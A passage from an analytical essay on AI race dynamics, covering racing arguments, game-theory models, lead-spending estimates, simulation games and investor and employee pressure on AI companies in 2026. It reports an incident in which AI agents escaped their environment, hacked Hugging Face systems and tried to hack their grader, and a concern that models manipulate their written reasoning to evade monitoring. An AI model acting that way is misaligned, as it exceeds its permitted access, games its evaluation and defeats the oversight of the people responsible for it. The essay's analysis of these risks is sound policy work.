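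Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he quickly found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Bethe said Compton remained afraid because he never saw the calculations. Bethe's own memory may also have grown more certain over time. He called the idea "absolute nonsense" in 1991, but Bethe (1946) had called public concern about it "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination.

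The three-in-a-million figure attributed to Compton was never a meaningful probability. Polborn explains that any physical model of the explosion predicts either that the air ignites or that it doesn't, so the uncertainty is whether the model is right. Bomb designers sometimes used the wrong model. One early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Polborn suggests that a realistic estimate of the danger might have been nearer 1%. That seems high, since a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists found that the air would always lose more energy to radiation than it gained from fusion. AI developers have no comparable calculation. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the field lacks a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise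 from their training to new situations.

The German evidence is weaker. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of ruling a burning planet. Polborn infers that this fear contributed to Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb. Ball instead attributes the decision to German physicists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war. Speer's account is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe held Germany back, because he published it more than 25 years later, after serving a prison sentence for war crimes, and also recalled Hitler joking about scientists setting the globe on fire.

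Compton's stated preference also does not account for a German bomb. If an American bomb could ignite the air, so could a German one, and American restraint would have saved the world only if Germany failed to build a bomb or chose not to. Time's *Atomic Age* reported after the war that most of those asked to join the project did so believing that discovery "could not be stopped" and that America and its allies had to get there first. According to Nautilus, Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb was a terrible thing but worked on it during the war because he assumed that German scientists had had the same idea.

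### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

AI developers now use the same argument. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI is feasible soon.
2. If we stop, somebody else will build it anyway.
3. They would build it less carefully or use it for worse ends.
4. Those who come later could not undo the result.
5. Our taking part does not make the others so much faster or more careless that it cancels the benefit.

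Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for a national race to AGI rests on versions of the first four, and they direct much of their criticism at the fifth.

Amodei's version, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He adds that building it too fast is reckless, and concludes that Anthropic should take part carefully rather than race at any cost. He is also more hopeful than the fifth premise, because Anthropic's commercial success while taking care is supposed to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

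The argument about authoritarian powers is a better reason for the United States to stay in the race than for any one company to do so. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would benefit first, and they are also American. To justify its own participation, Anthropic must also claim that its American rivals are less careful, or that the United States would lose its lead without Anthropic.

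Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the national argument as a game between two states. The table shows one state's payoffs. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

With the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 because they think racing adds to several separate dangers. Solving alignment would deal with only some of them. A state could still misuse an obedient AI or start a war to stop its rival from getting one.

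They also cut the payoff of racing alone, from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. AI may improve in many small steps, none large enough to let the leader defeat a rival one step behind. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, which would be hard while AI companies cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models.

Even with the revised numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and slightly better if the rival races. A state that treats its rival's choice as fixed should therefore still race, and the case for restraint depends on changing that choice. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for instance from 90% to below 60%. The exact fraction means little, because the payoffs only rank the outcomes and any extra benefit from cooperation would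 make the required reduction smaller. But restraint clearly has to affect the rival's choice substantially.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no true race to AGI in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers let anyone download their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China had imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that the US government had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost all the talk of China racing to superintelligence comes from people and organisations associated with the United States. If China is not racing, the United States could provoke the race it fears by preparing to win it.

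Supporters of racing also say that a lead can give a country time to work on safety. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt each step. They argue that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and might refuse to join the regime afterwards. The American government might not use the lead for safety, since the Trump administration had shown little concern about alignment. They also question whether an American victory would be much better than a Chinese one, because a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

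These objections are much weaker when a company makes the argument about other companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are clearly competing to build more capable AI, and the others are unlikely to all stop if one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless of what the state does. They consider such certainty unrealistic between states, but it fairly describes how the AI market looks to a single company. The evidence about China is also mostly public, and a government that wanted to race in secret would try to produce the same public evidence.

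Another reply is that stopping would also slow safety research. Pachocki notes that advances in alignment and monitoring have usually come from work on more capable AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research but answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Legislatures and diplomats can't simply work faster to keep up.

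Pachocki sees defence as the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Criminals and rogue AI agents will have powerful AI, so defenders need powerful AI to secure computer systems and invent new protections. This argument doesn't depend on the winner gaining a decisive advantage or on China being hostile. But defenders only have to stay ahead of attackers, which may require much less speed than beating every other company. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

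People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about whether to take part in the race. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Axios reported, but he said that Anthropic was trying its best. The two seem to disagree more about whether Anthropic's participation helps than about how dangerous AI is.

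### Why the least worried developer decides

The people who run AI companies are a self-selected group among those who understand AI. Anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found an AI company, and employees who come to think so may leave, as Coxon did. Similarly, according to Time, a few physicists were horrified by the plan for the Manhattan Project and refused to join, which left the work to colleagues who were less horrified or thought it necessary.

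This *selection for optimism* is a plausible inference rather than a measured effect, and employees like Hubinger don't fit it. Some people join AI companies because they fear the technology and would rather build it themselves than leave it to others. AI companies may therefore select more for people who trust themselves to be careful than for people who think the danger is low.

A group of developers can start a project that is too dangerous even if none of them is unusually optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that several developers could each start a risky project, that all of them want what is best for the world, and that each judges the danger for itself. If the project is too dangerous, it will still go ahead if just one of them underestimates the danger.

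If five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe project to be safe, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 67%. Each developer would have to cut its chance of error to about 4% to bring the combined risk down to the 20% posed by a single developer.

The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent, so that one developer's mistake makes another's no more likely. But developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one proceeds would stay at 20%. Suppose instead that all five make the same mistake 10% of the time, and that in the other 90% of cases they err independently, often enough that each is wrong 20% of the time overall. The chance that at least one proceeds is then about 50%.

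Nobody in this example cares who wins. Competition makes the problem worse, because once one developer goes ahead, the others have less reason to hold back. In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained competitor. Being more careful than that competitor lowers a developer's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium they all adopt the same level of restraint. The competitor most willing to risk catastrophe for victory determines how strict that level can be. Persuading most leaders that AI is dangerous may then achieve very little if the most reckless one isn't persuaded.

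Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group's judgement. A developer that is alone in thinking a project safe should suspect that it has made a mistake. If the five developers voted and all obeyed the majority, the chance of going ahead with the unsafe project would fall from 67% to about 6%, again assuming independent errors. A common rule that stopped any developer from proceeding on its own judgement alone could have the same effect.

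A country acting alone can also help everyone. Rendall and colleagues point out that if one country finds a way to align advanced AI and shares it, others are likely to adopt it, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

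### How beliefs changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI paused some of its development.

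Amodei said the incident was one of two reasons he had decided that AI companies must slow down. He argued that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones involved, could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement.

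Amodei had also changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI models were too weak to show researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying dangerous AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. In the terms of the break-even rule, he now thought caution would raise *g*, the chance of a good outcome if his side won, by more. He was as worried as before about authoritarian states winning, and wanted a coordinated slowdown that would preserve America's lead.

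Pachocki published his essay the same month. He thought the incident showed that the agents had failed to apply what they learned in training to a new situation. They respected the boundary against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had learned. He was also losing confidence in OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write down, because the models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at solving problems without it.

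Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own "as needed". He also doubted that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole. But he said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier.

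Public statements like these are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. AI progress was also speeding up around the time of the Hugging Face incident, so it is impossible to tell how much the incident mattered by itself. Both men already took the danger seriously, so their change of mind doesn't show that such an incident would persuade someone who doesn't take it seriously.

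Two days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. An accident at an American company gave him no reason to think otherwise.

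## How being ahead or behind changes behaviour

Two decision-makers who agree about the danger of AI may still act differently because one is ahead in the race and the other is behind. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for four months to test and secure its AI and still finish two months before its closest rival. Researchers call this *spending* or *burning* a lead.

How much a delay reduces a developer's chance of winning depends heavily on how far ahead or behind it is. Suppose that the chance of a good outcome is 70% if the developer wins at full speed and 50% if its rival wins. To account for uncertainty about the finish, suppose also that the developer's final lead follows a normal distribution around its expected lead, with a standard deviation of three months. The last column of the table applies the break-even rule to a two-month delay.

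| Developer's position | Chance of winning at full speed | Chance of winning after a two-month delay | Chance of a good outcome its AI would need to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead | 98% | 91% | 72% |
| Two months ahead | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Level | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Three months behind | 16% | 5% | Over 100% |

The clear leader should accept the delay if it makes its AI slightly safer. In an even race, a competitor should accept the delay only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by at least 20 percentage points. The laggard should refuse the delay even if it would make its AI perfectly safe.

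The laggard also gains the most from cutting corners. If doing so let it finish two months sooner, its chance of winning would rise from 16% to 37%, and the risk would be worth taking as long as its AI still had at least about a 59% chance of a good outcome. Finishing two months sooner would raise the leader's chance of winning by less than two percentage points.

These calculations assume that only the winner's AI can do harm. If a losing developer can also cause a catastrophe, its caution helps whether or not it wins, so a developer that is behind has more reason to slow down. A leader may also be able to slow down by more than its lead over second place. If the second-place developer would be just as careful, the leader can let it pass, and how much the leader can slow down depends on its lead over the nearest reckless competitor.

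Some leaders are reluctant to give up a lead because they think it gives them influence. Amodei values a lead for this reason, though he accepts that a company can also have some, weaker influence from behind. Mowshowitz emphasises that concession because a company that can set an example from second place has less need to race for first.

Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. Holding back Mythos mostly reduced Anthropic's lead in the market, while the later delay to pretraining reduces its lead in development.

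### When a laggard gambles

Not every laggard takes risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states competing to use a dangerous new technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more about the technology, or immediately use either a more powerful version or a safer one. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up.

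If the laggard is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits. If it then catches up, the danger rises because it becomes a serious competitor. But if the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard is close enough to have a chance of winning, it uses technology it doesn't yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who can still win, but only by taking a short cut. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to take that risk to win.

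A desperate laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may use the technology early to stop the laggard from using a more dangerous version first. Between bitter enemies, a small lead may therefore be more dangerous than no lead, which complicates the result from Armstrong and colleagues' model that a leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows relative to enmity.

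### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe choices

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis, published in July 2026, covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. They also earned points in each round:

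| Player's choice | Points if the opponent chooses Safe | Points if the opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, there was a 20% chance that the computer would end it after each round, so nobody could plan extra effort for the final round. The average race lasted 9.6 rounds.

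A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was fixed for each pair.

With the 90% maximum, two players who chose Safe throughout a nine-round race would get 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once, because that single choice could win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

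From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of lotteries, to affect how they played, but it did not.

The opponent's last move mattered more. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

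The evidence about position is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Across all situations, leaders did not play more safely. This may be because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders were already inclined to choose it. The researchers also examined position only after their planned tests had found nothing, which makes a chance finding more likely.

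The experiment's main limit as evidence about AI is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A player who was losing could choose Unsafe without risk, because setbacks applied only to players who won or tied. In an AI race, an accident caused by a developer that is behind could kill everyone. People might take more care if their gambles endangered others, or less, because being careful would no longer protect them from a reckless rival. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. It also cannot show how much more safely people would act without a rival, because every participant had one.

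### What players do in simulated races

Role-playing games come closer to the choices that real decision-makers face. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. They act openly or in secret, and divide their researchers between capabilities and safety. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

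In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI, for instance by hacking its research. Companies close to building this AI tended to neglect safety until the last moment and then rush to catch up, even though they had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Some players did pause earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced AI, and those games often ended better.

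The attacks suggest that a leader cannot assume it will be able to use its whole lead. The longer it waits with a powerful system almost ready, the more time a frightened rival has to steal or sabotage the system. The facilitators came to think that success depended on a prior agreement guaranteeing that the losing states would stay independent, which would give the side in second place less reason to attack.

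These games are weak evidence of how often real leaders would behave this way. Three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on players' actions and later wrote up what they remembered. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and many players already worried about its risks. That should have made them more cautious than average, so their refusal to wait at the end is surprising. But they were playing to win a game that would soon be over, with no lives at stake. And because several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, the games rarely tested what a clear leader would do.

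### When it helps to know a rival's position

The side in second place can attack or gamble only if it knows, or guesses, that it is behind. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (GovAI, 2022), Emery, Park and Trager examined when such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. They adapted Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, so that a higher score only makes winning more likely. A race is *decisive* if a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning.

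Learning a rival's capability can have two opposite effects. Competitors who discover that they are far apart take fewer risks, because cutting corners would probably not change who wins, but those who discover that they are close cut corners to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger in a very decisive race, so publishing everyone's capabilities adds to the danger. If luck plays a larger part, publication often makes the race safer, because cutting corners achieves less and all but the closest competitors become more careful once they know where they stand. Competitors who know only their own capability have to allow for a close race, so they keep taking risks.

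Emery and colleagues also model races in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the danger grows, because the loser is usually the side that was behind, which takes less care, and because each side is tempted to leave safety to the other.

If this model is right, the leading American companies might race harder if they knew exactly how close they were to each other, but the United States and China might race less if both knew that the gap between them was wide. Recursive self-improvement could undo the second effect by turning a small advantage into a large one, which would make the race more decisive. Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one leaves out the benefit of watching a rival and responding.

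### How large the leads are

Outsiders usually estimate leads from released models, which are weak evidence about unreleased ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the race between American companies is so close. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half of its lead.

A company that plans to give up some of its lead next year cannot count on still having one. In September 2026, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from the other American companies, which would find it hard to catch up. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last of them ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

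Estimates of the American lead over China vary more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) compares several, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) gives another.

| Source of the estimate | American lead over China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | About 7 months | Release dates of comparable models |
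| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus two months for unreleased models |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own judgement |
| Institute for Progress, a think tank | About 13 months | Sixteen times as much computing power, if China could not copy American models |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1 to 2 years | Ten times as much computing power |

The lower figures come from comparing actual models, and the higher ones from calculating the lead that the American advantage in chips should produce. Copying explains much of the difference. Chinese companies use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and the Institute for Progress estimates that this cuts the American lead by about six and a half months. They also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper as it ages.

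Because of this copying, an American slowdown might shorten the lead less than it seems to. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shorten the lead more, but not in proportion, because each step forward takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about that much.

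These savings depend on China continuing to rely on American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If such defences work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will also depend less on American companies, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

### How much of a lead anyone would spend

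A nine-month lead over China would be too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei has in mind, even if every American company slowed down together. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted possible futures by how much time the people in charge would be willing and able to spend on preventing an AI takeover.

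| Scenario | Who holds back | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Major powers, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| Plan B | The US government, which makes gaining time for American developers a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
| Plan C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead without serious government help | Up to about 9 months |
| Plan D | Almost nobody; the leading company races while a few concerned employees do what they can | Close to none |

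As TIMEWELL explains, the AI Futures Project later used the same letters for somewhat different plans in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where Plan B means sabotaging China.

Amodei's year or two falls in Plan B, so a government would have to provide it. A company acting alone can reach only Plan C, which gives it a few months. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, advise such a company to keep advancing until its AI could do nearly all research on AI and its safety, and then pause. A month of safety work achieves more with the help of such systems than it would earlier. They say the company should use most of its lead at that point but keep some in reserve, so that it doesn't have to rush to build the next generation of AI.

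They make an exception for a company with poor security. If its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, the company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because its rivals slow down too. By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay came early, since Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help. But Anthropic is using part of the time to protect its next model from theft, and a theft could wipe out the rest of its lead.

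Greenblatt and Larsen write that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of Plan C, because a few months may not be enough. They also consider a company that stops advancing altogether, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them whatever it learns about safety. They think this could look obviously right in hindsight, but they expect chief executives to push hard to stay ahead.

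## Pressure from investors, customers, staff and boards

A chief executive who wants to give up part of a lead needs other people to go along with it. When a company postpones a training run, its investors wait longer for revenue from the new model. Customers may leave for a rival with a better model, and employees who own shares may lose money. Investors, customers and employees can all make a delay more expensive, and some can campaign for one, but only the managers and the board can order one.

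### What a delay costs investors

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear. In a sample week in July, it spent about 6% of its AI research computing power on safety.

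Anthropic's public IPO filing of 26 October 2026 warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company's progress. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its models against theft.

These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen. Companies list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over an omission, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But the warnings also give the company some legal cover, because shareholders who read before buying that safety might cost money will find it harder to sue if it does.

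In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He noted that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. The delay disclosed in the same filing is only weak evidence against this, because it lasted weeks and Amodei thinks alignment work could use an extra year or two.

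A delay could lose a company a lot of revenue. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock analysis, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about $17 billion. If all of this growth came from new models, and a six-week delay pushed back every later model by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. At the third quarter's level, that is nearly $3 billion a quarter. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the growth comes from customers who are only beginning to use existing models, but it could be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed.

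Anthropic can afford a short delay to pretraining. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share offering and an accompanying private sale raised roughly $107 billion more. The delay may even save some money, because chips that are not training a new model can serve customers, which could reduce the need to buy extra computing power at short notice. The company spent $5 billion on such purchases in the third quarter.

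A halt lasting years would be much harder to pay for. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September. Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers or do safety research during a halt, but its revenue would have to keep growing to pay for them once its cash ran out.

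Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so ordinary shareholders cannot vote down a delay. But they can sell their shares, which could lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money and to pay employees in stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because it has a legal duty to consider the public benefit.

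### How the shares moved on 30 November

On the day Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the start of trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They rose 15.9% over the whole day (*Anthropic Aktie Prognose*).

| | Share price | Change since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | $91.88 | |
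| Monday's opening price | $96.71 | +5.3% |
| Monday's highest price | $108.99 | +18.6% |
| Monday's close | $106.45 | +15.9% |

Investors may not have been rewarding restraint, because they had another reason to buy that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported in advance that MSCI would add Anthropic to its global share indexes at Monday's close. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, whatever they think of the company. Other investors could buy early, expecting to sell to those funds, and the shares had already risen by about 11% on Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). There was also speculation about strong November sales and an announcement on encryption.

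Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks, as Tech Trenches pointed out, so the price rise is almost no evidence of whether they liked it. It does suggest that they did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster, since a very large loss of confidence would probably have shown in the price even on a day like that.

Investors might object more to a rule that slows every AI company than to a delay by one. Index funds own shares in Anthropic's competitors too, so they gain or lose little when one company slows down and another overtakes it. A slowdown of the whole industry would cost them much more. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

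### Customers and the "race to the top"

Customers can move their spending within weeks when a company's models fall behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and it soon attracted about 13% of business spending on AI in data from the corporate card company Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 144% in the second quarter, so growth was likely to slow in the third anyway, but Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to models that compared badly with OpenAI's.

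Amodei's "race to the top" relies on the market to push companies into copying one another's responsible practices, and hiring is his main example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The strategy works best when the company using it is ahead, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

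The evidence for the hiring mechanism is Amodei's recollection, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. In a public case that fits, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

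Copying this practice barely slowed OpenAI, because a company can give evaluators access while it trains its next model. To match a delay, a rival would have to slow down just when it had a chance to catch up. It would slow down to attract recruits only if many good researchers preferred a slower company, and some of the best want to work on the most capable models. The race to the top may therefore spread testing, monitoring and disclosure more easily than delays.

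Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and that it draws other companies into both. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad bargain. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care. Even so, he expects the hiring mechanism to have good effects in most cases.

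The political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubts that companies will police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they hinder the company. He is particularly sceptical of evaluators who work inside an AI company. Supervisors can work effectively inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing would either depend on the AI company for a competitive salary or earn far less than the employees they work beside, and eventually apply to join them.

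Karpf was writing in September. Anthropic has since postponed a training run, but not its stock market debut.

### What employees asked for in July 2026

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and Karpf mentions offers to top engineers worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. People that hard to replace can put pressure on their employer. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the employees, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort*.

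The number of signatories grew from about 1,100 on the first day to 1,324. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces the comparison in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
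| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many people at Meta also signed, but Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. The senior signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The statement is weaker evidence of support for restraint than it appears from the names on it. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, thinks this wording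 let people sign without believing it was time to slow down or taking a position on whether AI could kill everyone.

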